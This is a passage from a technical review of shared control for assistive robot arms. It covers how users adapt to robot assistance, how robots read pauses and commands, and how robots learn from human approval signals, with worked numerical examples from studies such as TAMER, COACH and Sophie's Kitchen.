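*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared motion with other signals, but for a four-legged robot that nobody was steering. In an online study, 210 people watched videos of the robot and predicted what it would do next. They were right about 14 percent of the time without a signal, 44 percent when the robot leaned or gestured, 58 percent with lights, 82 percent with speech and 88 percent with text.

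Text and speech had a large advantage in this test because they stated the answer, for example that the robot was turning left. Cohen and colleagues also enlarged the robot's display in the videos and did not optimize its body movements for legibility. Viewers could give the video their full attention, but someone steering a robot arm can't do that with a tablet.

Liu and colleagues argue that displays split the user's attention between the arm and the screen, whereas legible motion appears where the user is already looking. Some of Belsare and colleagues' participants liked sparse speech because they didn't have to look away from the objects. In a second hallway experiment with another 45 people, Goyal and colleagues found that legible motion helped even distracted walkers move smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. A robot coming down a hallway is easy to notice,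 but a user who has turned to talk to someone will not see which way a gripper swings, while a voice or a wristband could still get their attention.

Legible motion also needs no extra device, whereas Belsare and colleagues used a tablet, headphones and an additional camera above the table. Several of Mullen and colleagues' participants, who were young and could take the HoloLens off themselves, disliked wearing it for long. Mullen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary screen might work as well as the headset when paired with a wristband, but they did not test this. Each channel excludes some people, such as those who can't see a screen well or can't feel a vibration on the wrist.

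A box on a screen can show the robot's guess as soon as the robot has one. Legible motion makes the reach longer, and the user has to watch part of the movement before the guess is clear.

Frequent changes in the robot's guess are also worse when they alter the arm's motion than when they only make a box on a screen flicker annoyingly. Suppose the robot aims 30 degrees left or right, towards whichever object it guesses the user wants, α is 0.4, and the user pushes straight ahead. Each time the guess changes, the gripper's course swings from about 12 degrees on one side to about 12 degrees on the other.

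Displays have a clear advantage where objects stand in a row or one behind another, because a box on the screen can mark the middle object as easily as any other. Speech is less precise here, since a user who hears "bottle" can't tell which of three identical bottles the robot has chosen.

Showing the robot's guess on a screen instead of through exaggerated motion could matter most when the robot is confident and wrong. Exaggerated motion reveals the mistake but makes it harder to override. An on-screen box around the cup can reveal the same mistake without adding to the force the user has to overcome, provided the user looks at the screen in time.

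## How users change their behaviour when a robot assists them

A display can improve the robot's guess only if users steer differently after seeing it. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) present two studies in which people steered differently when the robot was helping. Most goal inference assumes that assistance has no effect on steering, so someone who wants the tissue would give the same command from the same position with or without the robot's help. Aronson and Short call this the stationarity assumption.

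### A convenient assumption

In the first version of hindsight optimization, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) assumed that users do not know the robot is helping (*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*). The software can therefore treat users as though they were steering alone, so for each goal it only has to calculate how well a command would work if nothing else moved the arm.

Without the assumption that the user doesn't respond to the robot, the calculation is circular. The user's best command depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on the robot's belief, which in turn depends on how it interprets the user's command. Some models do let the user respond to the robot, but Javdani and colleagues considered the one they discussed intractable for continuous positions and movements.

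*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) models how the user and the robot respond to each other, but stops after a few steps. The first modelled person ignores the robot, as the stationarity assumption requires. The method then calculates the robot's best response to that person, the best response of a person who expects that robot, and so on. During the task, the robot compares the actual motion with what each kind of person would have produced, estimates how probable each kind is, and chooses its help based on all of these probabilities. This worked better than assuming the single most likely kind of person, but it was tested only in simulations with artificial users.

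If the assumption is false, the robot can misinterpret a sensible command. Suppose the robot correctly guesses that the user wants the tissue, giving it a probability of 81% against 19% for the cup, and exaggerates its motion by aiming 30 degrees to the left. The user would rather go straight to the tissue and, with α at 0.5, can do so by pushing 20 degrees to the right. But the software interprets the push as though the user were steering alone. With β at 10 per centimetre, it calculates that someone who wants the cup is about 1.8 times as likely to push this way as someone who wants the tissue. After three such pushes, the robot rates the cup as the more likely goal.

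Users' adaptation can also help the robot. A user who notices the arm drifting towards the cup may push much further left than they would without assistance, which gives the robot clearer evidence that they want the tissue.

### Popping bubbles with and without help

In Aronson and Short's first study, 24 people, most of them students, used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting around a screen. The ball moved so fast that it was hard to control. Each person played for a minute each with direct control, α at 0.5 and α at 1, in varying order. At α = 1, the keys did not move the ball and only changed the robot's estimate of which bubble the player wanted.

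Players popped more bubbles at each higher level of assistance. They also described different strategies. The table shows the counts, and a player could mention more than one strategy.

| Strategy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific plan, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
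| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Pressing as little as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With α at 0.5, many players steered roughly towards a group of bubbles and left the precise aiming to the software. With α at 1, ten of the 24 players pressed keys at random, and the software used every press to infer which bubble they wanted. This didn't lower their scores, presumably because one bubble was as good as another. Random presses might well bring the wrong object to someone who wants a particular one, such as a cup when they wanted a tissue.

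The recorded key presses fit these accounts. Players changed direction most under direct control and least with α at 1. The key presses alone would be weak evidence against stationarity, because assistance moves the ball to different places, where even a player with a fixed strategy would press different keys. The players' descriptions are stronger evidence, because a player with a fixed strategy would not give up on aiming.

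### Reaching a cup against the robot's pull

In their other study, Aronson and Short set up a Kinova arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to grab one of two cups of sweets. The robot's list of goals contained three empty spots in a triangle around the cups, but not the cups themselves, so its assistance kept pulling the gripper away from where people wanted it.

Thirty people made four attempts each with α at 0.5 and succeeded in 42 of the 120. Their next four attempts depended on how well they had done:

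| Successes in the first four attempts | People | Setting for the next four | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | α = 0.2, half speed | 61 of 64 |
| 2 | 9 | α = 0.5, as before | 16 of 36 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | α = 0.8, 1.5 times the speed | 10 of 20 |

Everyone picked up a cup at least once. Aronson and Short conclude from this that people must have adapted, since someone steering as if under direct control could not have overcome the pull. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a person who simply kept pushing towards the cup from wherever the gripper was would resist some of the pull, especially with α at 0.2.

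The evidence of learning is modest too. The nine people who continued at the same level had by definition succeeded in 18 of their first 36 attempts, so their success rate did not rise with practice. Across all 30 people, the second half of each set of attempts went slightly better than the first. Thirteen people had one more success in the second half, 13 had the same number and four had one fewer.

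Several participants said they looked for a place above the cup where the arm would hover almost by itself, and only then started lowering it. Nobody had designed the system to have such resting points. One participant reported first moving the stick around just to see how the arm responded. A goal-inference system would have treated those movements as evidence of a goal.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, explain where the resting points come from. In a simplified version of hindsight optimization, where the user's commands affect only the belief, the arm always moves towards one point:

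resting point = Σ *b*(*g*) × position of *g*

With a belief of 81/19, this point lies on the line between the tissue and the cup, 1.9 centimetres from the tissue. Each push shifts the belief and therefore the point, and the arm follows. The user steers a target they cannot see, which Aronson and Short compare to controlling a car's speed only through its cruise control. In the public study, the cups stood inside the triangle of false goals, so for each cup some belief would hold the arm above it.

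### When users change their minds

Bayes' rule adds up evidence without limit, so the longer a user has pursued one goal, the more pushes they need to change the robot's belief if they switch to another. If someone pushes towards the tissue 30 times at the 10-degree angle used earlier, the odds for the tissue rise to more than 5,000 to 1, even ignoring the extra evidence each push gives as the gripper gets closer. If they then decide they want the cup, they need another 30 pushes towards it to bring the belief back to 50/50.

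Aronson and Short suggest letting old evidence fade. Before adding the evidence from each new push, the software multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.9, steady pushing towards the tissue never raises the software's belief that the user wants it above about 95 percent, and seven pushes the other way are enough to make the cup more likely. However, the belief also fades while the user gives no commands. If the user let go because the robot had guessed correctly, the software would slowly lose the correct guess unless it paused the fading.

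People sometimes change their goal because of the robot. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two bottles they wanted to clear from a table first, then programmed the robot to prefer the other one. The robot moved towards that bottle and used the person's response to estimate how adaptable they were. If they kept steering towards their own bottle, the robot lowered its estimate and eventually switched to their choice.

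By the last of three attempts, nine of the 16 people in this group were steering to the robot's bottle, while only two of 17 changed bottles when the robot followed their commands. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot. But people had little reason to care which bottle went first, and the experimenters had told them that the robot had "a mind of its own". People who need a particular object, such as a tissue, have no reason to accept a different one. The robot would also classify users as adaptable whether they had changed their minds or had given in because resisting was tiring.

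### Letting go as a sign of agreement

If people respond to what the robot shows them, the robot can use their response to check whether it is right. Hoegerman and colleagues tested this with a screen that displayed the probability the robot assigned to each goal as a percentage.

Hoegerman and colleagues began with an online study. Twenty-five people watched an animated arm start to move towards one of three coloured objects, then chose whether to steer it towards the green one or leave it alone. They were more likely to leave it alone when they could see the percentages. Ten other people used a gamepad to guide a real arm to a green cube, and they steered less when they could see the percentages. The researchers conclude that people leave the robot alone when it is right and steer against it when it is wrong. The significance tests they report cover leaving it alone and the total amount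 of steering, so the evidence that people steer against it is weaker.

They then changed the robot's model of the user to match. The user still weighs progress against effort, but Hoegerman and colleagues multiply the effort by the belief shown on the screen. The cost of a command *u* for someone who wants goal *g* is then:

cost(*u*, *g*) = distance to *g* after the push − distance to *g* before it + *b*(*g*) × size of the push

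Steering is worth the effort when the robot favours the wrong goal and *b*(*g*) is close to 0, but not when it already favours the right goal and *b*(*g*) is close to 1.

Suppose the screen shows 80 percent for the tissue and 20 percent for the cup. To keep the numbers simple, the user can only let go, at a cost of 0, or push 1 centimetre straight towards the object they want. With β at 2 per centimetre, a user who wants the tissue lets go with this probability:

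1 / (1 + exp(2 × (1 − 0.8))) = 40 percent

For a user who wants the cup, 0.2 replaces 0.8 and the probability of letting go is 17 percent. A user who wants the tissue, as the screen suggests, is therefore 2.4 times as likely to let go, and a single pause raises the robot's belief that the user wants the tissue from 80 to just over 90 percent. Under the ordinary cost, which leaves out *b*(*g*), both users would let go half the time, and the robot would learn nothing from the pause.

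The system that Hoegerman and colleagues built omits *Z*, the sum over all the commands the user could have given, from its belief update because *Z* is hard to calculate for a joystick that can move in any direction. Without *Z*, letting go of the joystick has the same cost of 0 for every goal, so it does not change the belief. The system treats letting go as agreement only through the separate rule that raises α while the joystick is idle.

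The new cost then matters mainly when the user pushes. In the same example, a push straight ahead fits both objects equally well, but it lowers the probability assigned to the tissue from 80 to 55 percent because, under the model, people who agree with the screen are likely to stop steering. A push aimed directly at the tissue from 60 centimetres away lowers it almost as much. So a user who agrees with the robot but keeps steering out of habit would seem to be objecting.

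Twelve people compared this system with ordinary hindsight optimization, with and without the percentages. They fetched a salt or pepper shaker, carried a drink to a mug and laid out a spoon or fork. The new system needed significantly fewer inputs in all three tasks, and people rated it higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. It differed from the others in the cost function and the rule for α, so it is unclear from this study which of these differences helped. A rule that gives the robot control whenever the user stops will reduce steering almost automatically if the robot guesses correctly.

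### Training people to steer more clearly

Users can also learn to give commands that are easier for the robot to interpret. From 60 centimetres away, with β at 10, about 11 one-centimetre pushes straight at the tissue raise the robot's belief that the user wants it from 50 to 81 percent. Two pushes aimed 30 degrees to the left raise it to 84 percent. The same kind of exaggeration makes a robot's motion legible to people.

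*Legible User Input for Intent Prediction* (Lee, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested whether people could learn to do this. Eight people with no experience of robots moved a robot's hand towards one of two targets. A camera tracked their bodies, and the robot's arm copied their arm movements. During training, a ring around the predicted target showed how confident the robot was, and the experimenters encouraged people to find ways of increasing that confidence. Before and after training, people did the same tasks without the ring or assistance. Lee and colleagues scored each movement by the robot's average confidence in the correct target during it.

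The scores rose significantly after training (p = 0.002). They rose more for the four people who controlled a virtual robot with a body like their own, which was much easier to steer. Lee and colleagues suggest that people learn best in a separate, simplified training session, because steering a real robot takes too much of their attention.

Eight people is a very small sample, and all of them trained, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In *Legibility of User Input in Assistive Teleoperation*, Lee compared trained people with a group that only practised, and reports a significant advantage for training. But the printed result (*t* = 0.278, p = 0.024) is inconsistent, because a *t* value that small is far from significant.

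It is also unclear whether people learned anything about this particular robot. They may have made movements that any observer would have found clearer, which works only if the software interprets movement as people do. Lee and colleagues point out that people who over-pronounce words for a speech recognizer can make its errors worse, because it was not trained on that kind of speech. One participant memorized which movement worked in which situation and did badly in the final test. Another thought a correct prediction was good enough and saw no point in making the robot more confident, which would have gained her nothing because assistance was switched off.

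### Showing users how the robot interprets commands

A robot could teach users how it interprets their commands while it helps them. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, call this interpretation a convention because others would work equally well. "Up" could mean the notepad and "down" the marker pen beside it, or the reverse, as long as the user knows which.

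Jonnavittula and Losey's robot estimates the user's most likely goal and calculates which user command would most increase the probability it assigns to that goal. It then makes the corresponding movement itself, provided this reduces progress by no more than a set amount. Jonnavittula and Losey build on Dragan and colleagues' work on legible motion, but their aim is for the user to copy the movement next time.

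Twenty-seven people took part, in three groups of nine. The first group used ordinary shared control and had to discover the robot's joystick convention by trial and error. The second received written advice, such as to point the joystick "left and down" for the notepad. The third used a robot that demonstrated the convention. People counted as successful if they completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average participant.

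When the task was to reach for a soup can or a notepad, the demonstrations worked better than trial and error at all three distances between the objects, and better than written advice at the two shorter distances, where exaggeration matters more. The demonstrations also worked best with a deliberately odd convention, in which small side-to-side movements of the stick meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "fetch the soup can". Such movements are probably easier to show than to describe.

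What people had learned did not carry over to a new arrangement of objects, where the robot's average confidence in the right goal rose by only 2 to 4 percent in all three groups. The arm gave no assistance in this test, so people may have seen no reason to exaggerate.

Eight of the nine people who saw the demonstrations adapted after one or two attempts. The ninth was confused by the robot's interventions and never adapted, instead pushing the opposite way to cancel them and go straight to the goal. Such pushes can lead the robot to infer that it has guessed wrong, as in the earlier example of the user who cancels the robot's swing. Jonnavittula and Losey propose adding written instructions so that people know why the arm is moving oddly.

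People with motor impairments may find it harder to exaggerate. A sip-and-puff user controls one axis at a time, so they cannot aim 30 degrees to the left. They might be able to use a convention based on short and long puffs, which the robot could demonstrate with short and long movements, but Jonnavittula and Losey tested only members of their university.

There is some evidence that disabled users also adapt to shared control. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) describes a public fair where people with limited use of their arms tried a robot arm that suggested directions of movement in place of the usual fixed ones. Most found it strenuous at first but liked it better after a short training period. The two who already steered their wheelchairs with head movements and smart glasses had the least trouble. This evidence is about how people felt about the controls and does not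 show whether their commands became easier for a robot to interpret.

### When letting go means something else

A pause is good evidence of agreement only if people seldom pause for other reasons. Hoegerman and colleagues' participants held a gamepad, and the researchers do not report that any of them had a motor impairment. Someone who steers with their breath or a weak hand might pause because they are tired or in pain, have lost their grip on the control, or have looked away from the screen. Nejati Javaremi and Argall note that the amount of help a person needs can change during the day with pain or fatigue, so the meaning of a pause may change too.

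A user's fatigue can greatly change what the robot should infer when the user lets go. Suppose the robot gives the cup an 80 percent probability of being the user's goal, and a user who agrees lets go 60 percent of the time. A rested user who disagrees lets go only 5 percent of the time, so letting go should raise the probability to 98 percent. A tired user who disagrees lets go 40 percent of the time, so letting go should raise it only to 86 percent. A robot that uses the rested user's rates for a tired user will be 98 percent sure of the cup when it should be 86 percent sure.

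The rule for α in Hoegerman and colleagues' system adds to the problem. If the user wants the tissue but stops to rest while the screen shows the cup as the more likely target, the gripper moves towards the cup, and the user must start steering again when they are least able to. A spasm causes the opposite mistake. The software treats the movement as an objection and reduces its help, although the user was content to let the robot continue.

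A robot can misinterpret a pause even if it initially leaves its belief about the user's goal unchanged. Under hindsight optimization, a pause far from any object does not affect this belief, but the arm keeps moving towards the most likely goals. Once the gripper is close to an object, Javdani and colleagues' formula counts staying there as evidence that the user wants that object. This makes sense if the user brought the gripper there, but if the robot did so while the user was resting, it treats the result of its own movement as evidence for its guess.

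Software that allows for unintended commands covers only part of how users change their behaviour when a robot assists them. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, list fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw among the reasons a sip-and-puff device may register the wrong command. They asked ten people to produce specific commands, such as a soft puff, and measured how often the device registered something else. They then used each person's error rates to block or replace unlikely commands, which reduced the time and the number of mode changes people needed to steer a simulated robot. Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024), in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, applied the approach to a real robot arm in case studies with people with spinal cord injuries.

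The 2020 model recognizes four actions: a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff. It has no category for doing nothing, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate pause from a rest. A designer could measure how often a person stops while steering without assistance, when a pause cannot mean agreement with the robot. The measurements would have to cover different times of day, since someone who rarely stops in the morning may need to rest every few seconds by the evening.

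Alternatively, the robot could ask the user for separate confirmation before taking over, as CASPER does with a key press. The user can then rest without handing over control, but needs an extra command on a device that may offer only four.

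## Teaching an assistive robot with rewards

A pause can mean agreement or exhaustion, so some robots learn from a more explicit signal. The person presses a button or moves a slider to show whether they approve of what the robot just did, and the robot gradually changes its behaviour based on this feedback. For someone who finds steering tiring, pressing a button may be easier than demonstrating the whole task. But the robot still has to infer which action, if any, the person was judging.

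### One step of learning

The robot takes an action *a* in a situation *s*. The person signals approval or disapproval, which the software records as a number *r*, such as +1 or −1. The robot then revises its estimate of how good that action is in that situation, and the cycle repeats.

The simplest approach treats the signal as a reward, something to collect as much of as possible. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, used a standard method of this kind called Q-learning:

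new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η × ( *r* + γ × best *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) )

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the robot expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts well afterwards. (In hindsight optimization *Q* was a cost, so lower was better.) The best *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation, *s′*. The learning rate η sets how far one signal moves the estimate, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Thomaz used 0.3 for η and 0.75 for γ. If every estimate starts at 0 and the user praises the gripper for moving towards the tissue, the estimate for that move rises to 0.3.

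When a person gives the rewards, counting later ones can teach the arm not to finish its task. Suppose each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a quarter, and the user praises the arm once for approaching the tissue and once for grasping it, which ends the task. The two rewards are worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. An arm that repeatedly approached and backed away, earning praise for each approach, would collect 1 + 0.75² + 0.75⁴ + …, or about 2.29. It therefore earns more by never picking up the tissue, unless the user also criticises every retreat. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers often ran into such "positive reward cycles".

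### Treating the signal as a judgement

When people press a "good" button, they usually mean that the action was right. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, is built on this idea. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes it, the robot learns to predict the person's judgement and then takes the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the update moves the prediction *H* towards the latest signal *h*:

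new *H*(*s*, *a*) = *H*(*s*, *a*) + η × ( *h* − *H*(*s*, *a*) )

The formula has no term for future rewards, so backing away from the tissue adds no reward. Once the gripper is close, the robot predicts a reward of +1 for grasping and 0 for retreating, so it grasps.

With TAMER, praise can make a robot abandon the behaviour it was meant to reinforce, as MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated on a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large signal, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. With invented numbers, the predicted reward might have been 5 for staying still and 4 for driving forward. A single press is worth 1, so with η at 0.3 it lowers the prediction for staying still to 3.8, below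 the prediction for driving.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose a different rule, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which changes the robot's policy directly:

change in θ = η × *f* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *f* is the person's signal. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise always changes θ in that direction and criticism always changes it in the opposite direction, so weak praise cannot undo the effect of earlier strong praise.

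The rule assumes that people judge an action against what the robot usually does. Suppose the user values reaching the tissue at 10, stopping halfway at 5 and going to the cup at 0. If the arm has been going to the cup every time, stopping halfway is 5 better than usual, so the user praises it. Once the arm usually reaches the tissue, the same stop is 5 worse than usual, so the user criticizes it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this difference the advantage of an action.

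To test whether people judge this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing some green squares. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. These signals would be contradictory for a learning algorithm built on the assumption that each action has one fixed judgement.

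With COACH, the wheeled robot then learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. It learned only the three simplest with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, so the result is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

### When the reward comes late

People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The researchers' robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time a person's feedback arrived.

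Even a slow robot can assign a user's feedback to the wrong action. Suppose an arm alternates every half second between moving left towards the tissue and right towards the cup. The user approves of the first leftward move and disapproves of the rightward move that follows. Each press comes 0.9 seconds after the start of the move it refers to, when the arm is already moving the other way. A learner that assigns feedback to the current action therefore reverses the user's meaning, recording the praise under "right" and the criticism under "left".

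TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the share for each time step depends on how likely it is that the user's signal came that long afterwards. If every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, two thirds of each signal in the example goes to the move the user meant and one third to the next move. The table shows the total credit after both presses, including for a user who is half a second slower.

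| Learner | Left (tissue) | Right (cup) |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the current action | −1 | +1 |
| Spreads the credit | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Spreads the credit, but the user is half a second slower | −0.33 | +0.33 |

Spreading the credit works correctly only for the user it was set up for. COACH has a similar setting, a fixed number of steps to look back. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked for its trainers and task. Someone who presses a switch with a weak hand may need longer still, and their delay may vary from press to press. Pausing after each action would avoid much of the problem but make the robot slower at everything.

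### What people meant by a reward

A reward can also mislead the robot when the user doesn't mean it as a judgement of a past action. Thomaz found this in *Sophie's Kitchen*, a computer game in which the player teaches a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie has to fetch a bowl, add flour and eggs, stir, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One correct sequence takes 28 actions. Players could see the whole kitchen but not Sophie's estimates. They could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it.

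MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* reports that 17 of 18 players taught Sophie the task. The instructions described rewards as feedback, but 15 players rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. No action in the recipe leaves an empty bowl there, so they must have meant that Sophie should pick it up next. The software instead applied the reward to the action Sophie had just taken. The option of clicking on objects may have encouraged this use of rewards, but players confirmed in interviews that they were trying to direct Sophie's next move.

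Players also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8 percent of their rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still acting almost at random. Some said they expected encouragement to work better. In an article also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that players may also have felt Sophie was ignoring their criticism, because a robot using Q-learning doesn't visibly respond to it until it is back in the same situation.

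Participants changed their strategy as they worked out how Sophie learned. Over the first three quarters of the session, they gave more and more rewards per action, and several said they had noticed the rewards were helping. They gradually stopped clicking on objects because it seemed to make no difference, and the software did in fact ignore which object they clicked. Other researchers have seen people reward less as training goes on. The two findings are compatible if people respond to what the learner seems to need.

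Thomaz then changed the game to fit what people were trying to do. In one version, players could right-click an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, and Sophie then chose an action involving that object. In another, Sophie responded to strong criticism by undoing its last action where possible, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. She compared each version with an unmodified game.

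| Change to the game | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player can direct attention | Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Player can direct attention | Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Sophie undoes criticised actions | Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Sophie undoes criticised actions | Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |

The undo version suits an assistive arm better. It requires no extra input from the user, and when the gripper backs away from the cup after one press, the user can see at once that the press has registered. Directing the robot's attention saved more actions but required more clicks, and learning still took 368 actions. At the first study's average of 0.77 rewards per action, that would mean about 280 rewards for one recipe, far too many for most people who use a sip-and-puff device.

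### A learner that looks before it acts

If people adapt to what they think the learner needs, the learner can help by showing them what it needs. In another version of the game, Sophie looked at objects before acting. The software listed the actions whose estimates were close to the highest, and Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each. Players could therefore tell that Sophie was unsure when it looked at several objects rather than one, and they could direct its attention while it was looking.

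More than 75 people played online. Thomaz compared players who saw this gaze with players who could direct Sophie's attention but saw no gaze. She counted Sophie as unsure when it had three or more actions to choose from and as fairly sure when it had three or fewer, so choices among exactly three actions count in both categories. The gaze raised the share of guidance that people gave when Sophie was unsure from 36 to 48 percent, and lowered the share they gave when it was fairly sure from 85 to 79 percent. The share they gave when Sophie had only one or two actions to choose from fell from 64 to 52 percent.

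People helped more when help was useful, but Sophie's gaze may not be the only reason. Looking at four objects took four seconds, so players also had more time to step in when Sophie was unsure. Without gaze, the wait was always the same. A version that paused for just as long without looking anywhere would have separated the effect of gaze from the effect of extra time. The tests were also one-sided, and the increase when Sophie was unsure (p = 0.027) would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test.

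Thomaz also tested gaze on Leonardo, a furry robot with an expressive face. People taught it the names of three buttons by pointing and speaking, then told it to switch them all on. For nine people, Leonardo looked where they pointed, shrugged when confused and glanced back at them. For another nine, it moved only when the task required it. The task took an average of 105 seconds with the expressive robot and 176 seconds with the other, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.082).

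When at least two errors occurred, the gap widened to 112 seconds versus 293 (p = 0.008). Judging from the averages, these groups had only six and four people. Still, the recordings suggest a good reason for the difference. If Leonardo was looking at the red button while someone tried to name the blue one, the person noticed and named the red one instead. With the other robot, people discovered the mistake only when it pressed the wrong button.

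Huang and colleagues applied the idea to a robot that learns from demonstrations. The teacher picked up an object, the robot indicated which bin it predicted, and the teacher put the object in the correct bin. Objects close to the bins belonged in the nearest one, and objects further away belonged in the bin of the same shape. Online, 87 people taught an on-screen learner that moved to the bin it predicted and stated its prediction.

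The benefit depended on what was wrong with the learner. One version started with a strong bias toward the nearest bin. When people could see its predictions, they showed it more of the outer objects, and it learned the task better. Another version could not detect shape at all, so it could never learn the second rule. Seeing its predictions led people to give it more examples, which did not help, but they got a more accurate idea of what it had learned. That could keep an assistive robot's user from relying on it for something it cannot do.

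The same signal was easy to misread on a real robot. Huang and colleagues had a two-armed PR2 turn its head towards the predicted bin, and 17 students taught it without being told what the movement meant. Nine worked it out. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or nodding. Only the nine who understood taught better when the robot used its gaze. Practice might explain their improvement, since everyone had first taught the robot without gaze, but the other eight had the same practice and did not improve. The robot also turned its head more slowly when its prediction was less certain, which almost nobody noticed. A sentence of explanation would probably have helped. An arm with no head could mark the predicted bin on a screen.

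### Choosing the nearest good action

In these experiments, people taught the learner without steering it. Under shared control, the user also steers, so the robot can learn what a push usually means from how the attempt turns out. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a system that learns this without a list of goals or a model of the user.

The software feeds the user's command into a neural network along with the sensor readings. The network estimates *Q* for every possible action and learns from two kinds of reward. One kind comes from rules that apply whatever the user wants, such as a penalty for tilting dangerously. The other comes at the end of each attempt and depends on whether the robot achieved what the user wanted. If a user's hand often slips to the right near the tissue, the network can learn, after enough successes and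 failures, that a push to the right there seldom means "go right".

The system does not simply take the best action, because people steer badly when the machine keeps ignoring them. It first discards the poor actions and then takes whichever remaining one is closest to the user's command. An action passes if:

*Q*(action) − *Q*(worst) ≥ (1 − tolerance) × ( *Q*(best) − *Q*(worst) )

Suppose *Q* is 10 for moving left, 9 for straight ahead, 4 for right and 0 for back, and the user pushes right. With a tolerance of 0.2, an action needs a *Q* of at least 8 to be acceptable, so the robot goes straight ahead, the acceptable direction closest to right. With a tolerance of 0.6, the minimum drops to 4 and the robot goes right as commanded. Reddy and colleagues call the tolerance α. The user has full control when α is 1 and the software does when α is 0, which is the reverse of the blending weight.

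The software always chooses an action that it rates as good enough, which an average of the user's and robot's commands might not be. When the user steers left around a vase and the robot would go right, the arm can go left. This depends on accurate estimates of how good each action is, *Q*, which the software learns from experience.

Reddy and colleagues tested the system in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player could see the flags. Twelve people, with an average age of 24, played 30 rounds alone and 30 with help. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. They also reached the target more often than the software did alone, though they crashed more often than it did. Some found that the help was inconsistent and slowed the descent too readily.

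The tolerance was 0.6 while players were pressing a key and 0 when they weren't, so letting go gave the software control. Reddy and colleagues added a "do nothing" key so that players could pause deliberately without giving up control. If the user has a spare switch, an assistive robot could use it the same way to distinguish a deliberate stop from a rest.

In a second experiment, four people tried to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object, such as a red chair. They could see only the camera's view, and the software knew where the pad was but not which object they had to film. People rarely reached the pad on their own but did so consistently with the software's help. However, the tolerance was 1 whenever they pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the drone either followed their commands completely or flew itself. People turned the camera towards the object and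 then let go of the keys. This was closer to taking turns than to having the software choose the good action nearest to the user's, so only the game tested the main idea with people.

The drone's pilots did not supply the crucial reward either. An experimenter who knew which object each pilot had to film pressed a button to indicate whether the camera was pointing at it. At home, only the user would know the goal, so the user would have to press the button after each attempt. One press per attempt is far less work than rewarding every action, but it gives the software much less information. To save time, Reddy and colleagues first trained the software in simulation and then adjusted it to each person.

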